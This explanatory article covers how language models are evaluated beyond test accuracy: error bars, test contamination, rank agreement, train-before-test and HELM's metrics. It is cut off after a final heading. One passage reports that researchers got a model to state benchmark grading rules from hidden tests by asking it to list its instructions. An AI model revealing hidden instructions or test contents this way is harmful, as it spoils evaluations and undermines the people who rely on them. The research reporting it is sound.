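# Evaluating generative and general-purpose AI beyond test-set accuracy: robustness, safety, toxicity and domain adaptation

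## What a held-out test score measures and what generative systems change

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. For most of the field's history, developers evaluated a model by testing it on new cases and reporting its accuracy, the share it got right. Accuracy works well for a program with one job and one right answer per case, such as reading a handwritten digit. It works less well for large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, because people ask the same model to write code, summarise a contract or offer emotional support. A model that does well on an exam may also still insult someone or explain how to make a poison. Evaluators therefore now also check things that a plain accuracy score leaves out: whether results hold up when a question is reworded,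 whether the model copes with a specialised field, how well it uses the documents it is given, and how often it produces abusive or dangerous text.

### Why accuracy on unseen data predicts anything

In benchmarking, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes it, developers split their data in two, use the training part however they like, and rank models on the test part. The test part, called the held-out test set, is kept out of training and used only to score the model. A metric is a rule that turns the model's outputs into a number, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a metric for scoring them. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from 1998, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in its usual form. On its 1999 leaderboard, a simple linear classifier misclassified 12% of the test digits, and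 the best system misclassified 0.7%.

The split matters because a program could score perfectly on its training images by storing each one with its label, which would not help it read the next envelope. If the test cases are random draws from the same source as the cases the model will meet later, and the developers settled on the model without looking at them, then the model has the same chance of being right on a test case as on a future one. The share of right answers in the test is then an unbiased estimate of that chance. Raschka's lecture slides *Model Evaluation 2* describe the condition as independence, meaning that nobody may use the test sample to choose the model or the model to choose the test sample. Accuracy on the training data does not meet this condition and usually overstates how well the model will do on new cases.

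Both assumptions can fail, and they did so long before chatbots. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, Census Bureau employees wrote the original training digits behind MNIST, and high school students wrote the test digits. A score on that split would have reflected both skill at reading digits and the ability to adapt to a different group of writers. MNIST's makers shuffled the two groups together, which fixed the mismatch inside the benchmark but did not help anyone who wanted to read other handwriting, such as doctors'. *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues' review of 107 surveys of evaluation practice, cites a failure of independence in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. About 10% of its test images had duplicates in the training set, and once researchers removed them, accuracy fell by as much as 14% in relative terms.

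### How far a score can be off by luck

Even a clean test has only so many questions. If a model's true chance of a right answer is p, a single question scored 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), and the average over n independent questions has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The observed accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points, so the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions. HumanEval, a popular set of Python problems, has only 164, so a score of 80% there has a margin of about 6 points, which is wider than many of the leads that developers announce.

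The formula treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool, an assumption that Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes explicit. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider pool of questions like them. Most people who quote a score want generalized accuracy, but two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without the data showing which has the better generalized accuracy.

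Test questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to miss them all. On DROP, a reading test built that way, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, since both tend to miss the same ones. For two models near 80% on 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points if one treats the scores as independent, but about 2.5 if the models' results on each question have a correlation of 0.5.

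The margin of error accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. It can be narrow even when the test is full of duplicates or uses handwriting from people unlike those whose writing the system will read.

### When the test is in the training data

Developers train language models on more internet text than anyone could read, and outsiders rarely learn what was in it. Test contamination is the presence of test items in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: copies of the benchmark's files, blog posts and teaching materials that work through its problems, question-and-answer collections used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset), and cheating. Paraphrases and translations of test items also count as contamination, and a search for identical strings will miss them.

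*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested whether four public base models (models before any fine-tuning) had memorized test questions. Each model was given a few solved examples and one test question, then allowed to keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the next questions of the test set in order, with their reference solutions, and in one case reproduced a typing error, "examble", from the original. Across the whole probe it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval this way, against 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. A low figure is weaker evidence than a high one, since a model may have seen a question without reciting it.

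To estimate how much the leaks affected scores, the researchers rescored each model with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.66%, or six of 164 problems. Only six problems had not leaked, and the model solved all of them. The adjusted score is a lower bound because it removes credit the model may have earned along with credit it did not. The model's true ability lies somewhere in the wide range between the two scores.

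A more useful question may be whether the order of the models survives. Here are the averages over 20 benchmark entries:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 1 | 4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 2 | 3 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 4 | 2 |

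Rank correlation measures how far two such orderings agree, from −1 (exact reversal) to 1 (same order). Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that keep their order minus the number that reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs. The four models here make six pairs, and only Hy3 and DeepSeek keep their order, so tau is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67. Spearman's rho uses the number of places each model moves. When there are no ties, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is a model's change in rank and m is the number of models. The models move 3, 1, 2 and 2 places, so the squares add up to 18 and rho is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8.

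Neither statistic accounts for the size of the score gaps. MiMo originally led Hy3 by 0.15 points, which could easily be noise, yet reversing that pair lowers tau as much as reversing ERNIE's five-point lead over MiMo. With four models, a single reversed pair changes tau by about 0.33, so tau is not very reliable for a list this short.

Keeping test data where developers cannot reach it is one defence against contamination. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme that runs volunteers' models on data held in a closed environment. This restores the test's independence, but outsiders cannot inspect the questions.

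### Many jobs, and no agreed mix of them

A model built to read digits will be given digits, but we can't predict in the same way what a general-purpose model will be given. *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era*, a 2025 survey by Cao, Hong and colleagues, even suggests that each prompt can count as a separate task. Whether future cases resemble the test therefore depends on who is using the model.

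Miller uses two invented models for another purpose, but they also show that a ranking can depend on how scores are combined. Galleon beats Dreadnought on a mathematics test, 65.5% to 63.0%, but loses on the coding test HumanEval, 83.6% to 86.7%, and on a multilingual arithmetic test, 75.3% to 78.0%. Averaging the three percentages puts Dreadnought ahead, 75.9 to 74.8, but pooling all the questions puts Galleon ahead, 69.1 to 68.4, because the 5,000 mathematics questions then outweigh the 164 coding problems. Which model is better depends on a weighting that should come from the intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

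### Many right answers

The simplest metric for text is exact match, which counts an output as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually after standardizing capitalization and spacing. It is easy to run and repeat, but a model that replies "It's Paris" gets no credit if the reference is "Paris". For translation, researchers have long used looser metrics such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences an output shares with a reference translation. But Liao and colleagues cite work in which changing only BLEU's settings moved a score by up to 1.8 points, on a task where the top two systems were 0.14 points apart.

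When the output is code, running it is a better check, but the tests can be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software repairs, each with tests that the model does not see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved reliably. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the full set. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct repair with a different function name fails. A model that memorized the original repair from its training data can reproduce the name and pass, so the faulty test rewards contamination. OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark.

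When no test or reference answer can score an output, a person can grade it, but this is slow and costs money. Evaluators increasingly use an automated judge instead, which is a model that scores another model's outputs, often against written criteria. These judges also make errors, including a tendency to score their own writing higher, and the errors do the most damage in safety tests.

Perplexity avoids grading answers altogether. A language model reads a text it has not trained on, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity depends on the probabilities p₁ to p_N that it gave to the tokens that really came next:

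perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives each token that actually appears in the text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing evenly among four options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report its logarithm, the cross-entropy loss. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a figure of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a body of OpenAI's internal source code. If that is a natural logarithm, as is usual, the perplexity is about 2.7.

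Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a shared measure for comparing developers' progress. It is fine-grained, with a data point at every token, but it does not measure whether an answer is true or safe, and it misses much of what happens after initial training. In a November 2026 post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on a general capability index still rose about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight reasoning models overall.

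### The prompt, and the luck of the reply

A language model's test score depends on both the model and the prompt, which somebody has to write, whereas a digit reader is simply given an image. On OpenBookQA, a school-science quiz, the *Benchleaking* prompt contained an instruction to reply in the form "the answer is (X)", then five solved examples, then the question. Another evaluator might leave out the examples and get a lower score because the replies are wordier and fail exact-match scoring.

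The same researchers also measured how often the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated grading rules that existed only in a benchmark's hidden tests. When the model worked on the tasks normally, an automated judge found such rules in 9 of 63 tasks (14%). When the researchers asked it to list its instructions and supplied the opening of its reasoning, the count rose to 34 of 66 (52%). Either figure is incomplete without the prompt used to obtain it.

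A model's score can vary even when the prompt is fixed, because models usually pick each token partly at random. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from variation in the model's answers to each question. Repeating the questions reduces only the second part. In his worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Separating the two parts can also reveal differences between tasks with similar average scores. NIST's researchers found that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies, but were noticeably steadier from one attempt to the next on the tables.

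### Rare harms

If one of the 1,000 answers in the earlier example changed from correct to a usable recipe for a nerve agent, accuracy would fall from 80.0% to 79.9%, far inside the margin of error. If a model produces such an answer once in every 10,000 replies, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a service that handles a million similar requests a day would send out about a hundred daily. Even when a test of 1,000 prompts finds no such answers, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence.

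Average accuracy counts every error equally, although some errors matter more to users than others. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on draft NIST guidance, called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" after testing 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs with twelve separate measures of reliability. They describe their findings as preliminary, and they used few benchmarks. Regardless of these findings, rare errors have little effect on an average, even when they are serious.

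Researchers who accept all of these difficulties still disagree about the remedy. On the accuracy-ranking view, held-out tests are meant to rank models, and they do so reliably when properly run. On the many-measures view, evaluators should measure several properties on the same tasks to reveal trade-offs. On the claim-first view, evaluators must state a claim and then show that the measure is evidence for it before they score any models. This requires them to first settle the question of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is said to measure.

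## The case for ranking models by test accuracy

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has made one of the fullest cases for ranking models by test accuracy, in a 2026 book and in papers with several co-authors. Hardt accepts most complaints about benchmarks, including that developers game them and that scores give a skewed picture of what models can do. Hardt's narrower claim is that if model A beats model B on one test set, A will usually beat B on another, even though their scores may change. A model that gets 85% on one set of photographs, for example, may get 70% on another set that looks similar. Hardt therefore calls rankings, rather than the scores behind them, the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

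Most of the evidence comes from the years before chatbots, when everyone who entered a benchmark normally trained on the same data.

### Test sets that survived heavy use

Adjusting a model after seeing its test results breaks the independence that a held-out test relies on, but machine learning researchers did it routinely. They posted test sets online and competed on them for years. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories.

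Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, provides a way to check how much harm this does. It splits each competition's test set at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants can submit as often as the rules allow and see their scores on the public part, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. If entrants have fitted their models to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

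Of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, all but one had private scores that closely tracked the public ones. In the exception, the organisers confirmed that the public and private test data were not random draws from the same source. Two more competitions had unusually large gaps among the top 10% of submissions, where the worst overfitting would be expected. One used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other had only 90 examples in its public test data. In the remaining competitions, the gaps were typically under one percentage point.

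Some overfitting probably happened. For the four largest competitions, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how large the gaps should be by chance alone. Most groups of submissions had more large gaps than expected, and the top submissions were furthest from chance. But these test sets were so big that even a tiny gap is statistically detectable. An effect of up to one percentage point could still decide a close contest, though it would rarely put a poor model ahead of a good one.

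### The same order on different pictures

The two parts of a Kaggle test set come from the same source, so agreement between them is little evidence of how models will perform on new data. ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, dominated image recognition in the 2010s. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for it. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) reports that accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new photographs, but models that had done better on the old test set generally did better on the new one. Accuracy fell by 40% to 45% on ObjectNet, a test set with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds.

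Those studies reused models that had already been trained on ImageNet. For a harder test, Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset of the same size that was as different from ImageNet as they could make it. They chose 1,000 unrelated categories that did not overlap with ImageNet's, and picked images from a web crawl by matching captions to category names, without checking the labels. They then trained nine network designs on it from scratch, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), with the same tuning budget for each.

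The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so the best design scored about one and a half times as high as AlexNet on both.

It may seem odd that unchecked labels did not spoil the order. Take a yes-or-no task in which a random fraction e of the labels are wrong. A model with true accuracy a will match the label when both are right or both are wrong, so:

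observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, a better model still gets a higher score. With 20% wrong labels, true accuracies of 90% and 80% become 74% and 68%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so detecting it takes more examples. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends collecting only one label per example when annotators are unreliable. The argument fails if the errors are not random, for instance if the labels come from a program that makes the same mistakes as one of the models being compared.

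ImageNot is strong evidence that the ranking was not specific to ImageNet, but it compared nine landmark designs from a decade of rapid progress, whose order is much more likely to hold than that of two models half a point apart. An earlier study that Salaudeen and Hardt cite found that rankings carried over less consistently to some smaller, older datasets. Every design in the ImageNot experiment was also trained on the same images, whereas language models are trained on different data.

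### Unequal practice

Language model benchmarks usually consist only of test questions, and developers choose their own training data. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student beats a stronger one by cramming. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such cramming "training on the test task", meaning the use of knowledge about the test's tasks during training. A developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark scores. Unlike test contamination, this doesn't require any test questions to be in the training data. The researchers regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

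To see how much it matters, they took 56 base models and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained after. They used two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers fitted an equation that takes this into account:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

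Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice data (about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K), and when they fitted the equation again, the lead had disappeared.

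That alone doesn't prove that practice caused the lead, so the researchers tried to produce one artificially. They gave some of the older models extra practice, which created a lead of about the same size over the rest. Giving all the models another round of practice removed it. The researchers also changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, a model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models had a large lead.

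| Benchmark | Models compared | Lead before equal practice (points) | Size of gap afterwards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Newer and older | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | Newer and older | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | Older, with and without extra practice | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | Older, with and without extra practice | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| ARC, asking for a letter | Newer and older | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, asking for a letter | Newer and older | 11.4 | 0.9 |

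The change of format is the most informative result, because a model that had memorized the answers should have done well in both formats. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more. After the practice, models with more computing power still scored higher, and the equation explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores.

Practice can also help on tests without fixed answers. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, Cohere found that models trained on more of the site's data won 20% to 30% more often. Cohere develops language models, so it has a stake in how the site ranks them.

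### Train-before-test

If evaluators can't stop developers from training models for a benchmark, they can give every model the same training before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks, covering subjects such as common sense, mathematics and medicine. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on the benchmark's own training questions, with five passes at each of three learning rates (how strongly each example changes the model). They kept the version that did best on a validation set of other questions and scored it on the test set. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They describe the procedure as measuring a model's potential, rather than its performance as released.

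The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after fine-tuning. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put 76% of the 1,830 possible pairs of the 61 models in the same order, and a tau of 0.76 means 88%. The typical number of disagreements therefore fell by half, from about 440 pairs to about 220. Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84, which suggests that much of their disagreement had little to do with mathematics.

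The researchers also found that the table of scores became "essentially rank one". If each row is a model, each column is a benchmark, and each entry is how far the model scored above or below that benchmark's average, the table has rank one when every entry is the product of one number for the model and one number for the benchmark. For example, a model whose number is 2 scores 6 points above average on a benchmark whose number is 3, and 3 points above average on a benchmark whose number is 1.5. When all the benchmark numbers are positive, every benchmark ranks the models in the same order.

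Real scores never fit this pattern perfectly, but principal component analysis finds the closest fit and the share of the variation that fit explains. That share rose from 70% to 86% after fine-tuning, and to 93% among Qwen models alone. The number for each model also tended to be higher if its initial training had used more computing power.

To test whether the fine-tuning itself created the agreement, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity before fine-tuning, on text from 2025 that the models could not have seen. Among base models, perplexity predicted the later benchmark rankings with an average tau of 0.78, so the order seems to reflect something already present in the models. For models that their developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51.

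Agreement may be lower elsewhere. The largest model had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 200 times as many as the smallest, so many of the pairs matched a large model against a small one. Models of similar size may be harder to rank consistently, although the size differences can't explain the improvement, since both versions of the test used the same models. The researchers also left out six benchmarks with odd fine-tuning results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

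### Practice without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute training data can affect scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Training every model on the same examples is therefore not fully fair if those examples suit some models better than others.

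Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers each test question 32 times, and training rewards the replies that match the most common answer, without using the correct answers to these test questions. The first stage can be essential, since one model that skipped it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies on a set of medical cases.

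With this method, the correlation between model rankings on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The method took 6.6 times as long as testing a model directly, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning. Practising on the test questions, even without the answers, would normally be a serious breach of the rules, so Wang and Heckel had models practise on half of one test and scored them on both halves, with nearly identical results.

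They also compared a mathematics model with versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions had led by 27 points on average, but giving all the models equal practice removed almost all of that lead. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers, stayed ahead. The method works poorly for code generation, where agreement between several attempts doesn't reliably indicate that they are correct.

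### What developers gain by practising

Equal practice could also change how developers behave. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) describe a benchmark as a game in which each developer has a model with some underlying ability and chooses how much effort to spend practising for the test. Its payoff is the reward for its place on the leaderboard minus the cost of that effort. The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing only its own.

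They first prove that in any equilibrium a weaker model cannot outrank a stronger one. The weakest model must therefore come last, so its developer might as well stop practising. The next-weakest model then stays ahead without practice, so its developer can stop too, and the same reasoning continues up to first place. In the only possible equilibrium, nobody practises. For this to be stable, no developer can find it worthwhile to overtake the model just above:

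cost of overtaking ≥ reward for the higher place − reward for the current place

If moving up a place anywhere on the leaderboard is worth more than the effort it takes, there is no equilibrium, and developers always have a reason to keep practising. According to the paper's abstract, current benchmarks create games without an equilibrium, but the theorem shows this only when that condition holds. In their worked example, the researchers assume a value for the reward.

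Fine-tuning every model before ranking them makes it harder for a lower-ranked model to overtake a higher-ranked one through extra training, because each further round of training helps less. With five sizes of Qwen model on Winogrande, a common-sense test, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the order of the untuned models. After every model had been trained for 3,000 steps, changing the order would have taken 384,668 more. The second figure extrapolates fitted curves to more than 100 times the measured range, so it shows only that overtaking would take far more training. The analysis also assumes that the more capable model always scores higher after equal training. This was roughly true of the Qwen models, but it might not hold across developers with very different training methods.

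### Closed models, released models and good enough models

Train-before-test requires access to fine-tuning, which some companies don't readily offer for their commercial models. Zhang and colleagues reply that the companies are at fault, and that wider use of the method would give companies a reason to offer access. That may be right, but it doesn't help people choosing between closed models now. Wang and Heckel's method has the same limitation, since it also changes the model's parameters. Evaluators of closed models therefore have only scores that mix ability and practice in unknown proportions.

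Many people also use a model as released, and for them the developer's preparation is part of the product. On the medical cases, MedGemma-3-4B scored 69.4% as released and 86% after fine-tuning. For a hospital that does not plan to fine-tune it, the first figure is the relevant one. However, scores for released models also partly reflect skills that users may never need, such as picking a letter from a list. Train-before-test is most useful to someone choosing a model to adapt, who also has to consider whether fine-tuning might damage its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues recommended making the method a default part of benchmarking in their 2025 preprint, but in the 2026 version they present it as a complement to testing models as released.

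A more basic limitation is that the best model in a ranking may still be too poor to use. If three models misread 30%, 35% and 40% of X-rays, their order could hold in every hospital without any of them being safe to rely on. Hardt's argument can't show that a model is good enough, because it starts from the observation that accuracy figures don't carry over to new data. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against applying their result to benchmarks used to measure what a model can do. Even for tasks like those in the original test, the top score is probably too high, because the model in first place usually had some luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calculates that halving this overestimate takes roughly four times as many test tasks.

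Finally, the single number that explains much of the variation in Zhang and colleagues' table measures accuracy, mostly on multiple-choice questions. None of the 24 benchmarks tests for abusive or dangerous output.

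## The case for measuring many properties on the same tasks

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, November 2022) is the main statement of the case for measuring many properties. It argues that a model must be accurate to be useful, but that good average accuracy is often not enough. People may also need a model to signal when it is unsure, cope with typos, treat different groups alike, avoid abusive language and run efficiently. The Stanford benchmark it introduced, HELM, scores all of these on the same tasks where possible.

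### A grid of tasks and metrics

Earlier benchmarks mostly scored accuracy, and researchers who cared about another property often built a separate dataset for it. RealToxicityPrompts, for example, tests for toxicity by having models continue sentence openings, some of them offensive. But a newspaper that wants a model to summarize articles needs to know how often the summaries will be abusive, and the model's response to offensive openings is weak evidence about that.

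Testing properties on separate datasets also hides trade-offs. If one model answers legal questions more accurately and another is less toxic on an unrelated test, a law firm can't tell whether it has to give up one quality to get the other. Bommasani, Liang and Lee add in *Language Models are Changing AI* that measuring all the properties together helps keep those other than accuracy from becoming "second-class citizens".

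HELM scores models on a grid of 16 core scenarios and seven metrics. Each scenario combines a task, a kind of text and a language, such as answering questions about film scripts in English. The team measured 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric (87.5%). Eight of the 14 missing combinations are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice tests, where models write no text of their own to check. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on two summarization datasets, where the team doubted that the measurements would be valid. Another 26 scenarios outside the grid test specific skills and risks, such as reasoning and the copying of copyrighted books.

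HELM tested 30 models from 12 organizations on these 42 scenarios, normally with the same five solved examples in the prompt for every model. Previously, published results for the average model covered only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised that to 96%.

### How HELM computed the seven metrics

HELM measures accuracy with whichever score researchers normally use for the task. This is exact match for multiple choice, and usually word overlap with a reference answer for short written answers.

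Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its results. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 70% confidence each, about 700 of them should be right. HELM takes the probability that a model assigns to its chosen answer as its confidence, sorts the answers by confidence, and splits them into ten bins of equal size. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

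ECE = Σ (nᵢ/n) · |pᵢ − aᵢ|

Here n is the total number of answers, nᵢ is the number in bin i, pᵢ is their average confidence, and aᵢ is the share that are right. Suppose a model gives ten answers, and we use two bins of five. In the first bin its average confidence is 0.6 and four answers are right, so the gap is 0.2. In the second its average confidence is 0.9 but only three are right, so the gap is 0.3. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. (The paper's appendix leaves out the absolute value in one version of the formula. Underconfidence in the first bin would then cancel most of the overconfidence in the second, giving 0.05.)

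The result depends on the bins. If we put all ten answers in one bin, average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE falls to 0.05. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, ask which bin widths are best. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that the confidence figures are useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't show which answers to check. HELM therefore also reports accuracy on the tenth of answers in which the model is most confident.

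To measure robustness, HELM alters each question by putting it in lower case, contracting phrases such as "it is", misspelling up to about a tenth of the words and adding extra spaces. A model gets credit only if it answers both the original and the altered question correctly. This test is milder than later ones that reword whole prompts. For two datasets, HELM also uses questions that people have edited so that the right answer changes. On one of these, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-J had an accuracy of 55% but a robustness of 3.6%. A model that answered yes to every question would score about as low, because it would get one question in every pair wrong.

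HELM measures fairness with the same worst-case scoring but different alterations, such as replacing standard American words with African American English ones or changing the gender of the people mentioned. It also compares results between groups when a dataset records who wrote or appears in each text. On tweets, Meta's OPT model scored 1.506 bits per byte for White English and 2.114 for African American English. Bits per byte is related to perplexity, and lower is better.

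HELM measures bias in the text a model writes, separately from the model's accuracy. For gender bias, it counts male and female words in the output and calculates how far the split is from even. With five male words and two female ones, the male share is 5/7, so the bias score is 5/7 minus 1/2, or 0.214. The maximum is 0.5. HELM measures racial bias in a similar way, using lists of surnames, and measures stereotypes by restricting the count to outputs that mention a given profession.

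Toxicity is the share of outputs that a classifier called Perspective API rates as at least 50% likely to be toxic.

HELM measures efficiency in both training and use. For training, it reports energy use and carbon emissions, which the team often had to estimate. For example, OPT used 992 chips at about 0.4 kilowatts each for 33 days, which comes to about 346 megawatt-hours after adding 10% for cooling and other overheads. For use, HELM estimates response time both on the provider's own equipment, without delays from other users' requests, and on standard hardware, which allows a fairer comparison between models.

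### What the 2022 results showed

Developers have long since replaced the models in the study, so the results are mainly useful as evidence about the metrics. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very closely correlated. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to how they measured robustness and fairness, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. On a right-or-wrong task, a model's robustness equals its accuracy multiplied by the share of its right answers that stay right when the inputs are altered. If that share were 90% for every model, robustness and accuracy would rank the models identically.

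Some models kept a smaller share of their accuracy than others, which the overall correlation does not show. On questions about stories, Microsoft and NVIDIA's TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model at 72.6%, but typos and the other alterations cut its score to 38.9%. On the common-sense test HellaSwag, a Cohere model beat TNLG v2 by 1.2 points on the original questions but trailed it by 1.8 points under the fairness alterations.

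Calibration was less predictable. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, with a correlation above 0.8, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, which also tests common sense, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error. A calibration score from one task therefore can't substitute for one from another, which is a good reason to measure calibration on every task where it matters.

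The two measures of harmful text, toxicity and gender bias, sometimes ranked models differently. T0++ was the most toxic model in head-to-head comparisons but among the three least gender-biased, while the original GPT-3 was one of the less toxic models but among the four most gender-biased. Models with better fairness scores also tended to have worse gender bias. Efficiency showed no strong trade-off with accuracy across all the models, but within a family the larger models were more accurate and less efficient.

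Toxicity was rare on the core scenarios. On three of the question-answering sets, every model's rate was below 1%. That is useful to anyone planning to use a model for such questions, but rates this low give little basis for ranking 30 models. When the team gave the models the toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, all of them produced toxic text much more often. Another test outside the grid, BBQ, contains questions that invite stereotypes. The three most accurate models on it were the only ones whose answers leaned towards common social prejudices when the text didn't give enough information to answer the question. Some of the clearest evidence about harm therefore came from the kind of separate dataset that the grid was supposed to improve on.

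HELM also showed how hard it is to compare models fairly, even with identical prompts. The team tried both of the multiple-choice formats that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later compared, with the options listed together or scored separately, and a third that adjusts the separate scores for how likely each option is on its own. Here are the accuracies of two models on OpenBookQA:

| Method | OPT | Anthropic-LM |
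|---|---|---|
| Options separate, adjusted | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Options separate | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Options together | 30.9% | 69.6% |

OPT is slightly ahead with the first method but almost 39 points behind with the third. The team concluded that it's unclear in what sense using one method for every model is fair. Differences in how much training the models had on exam-style questions may explain part of such gaps.

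### What later versions kept

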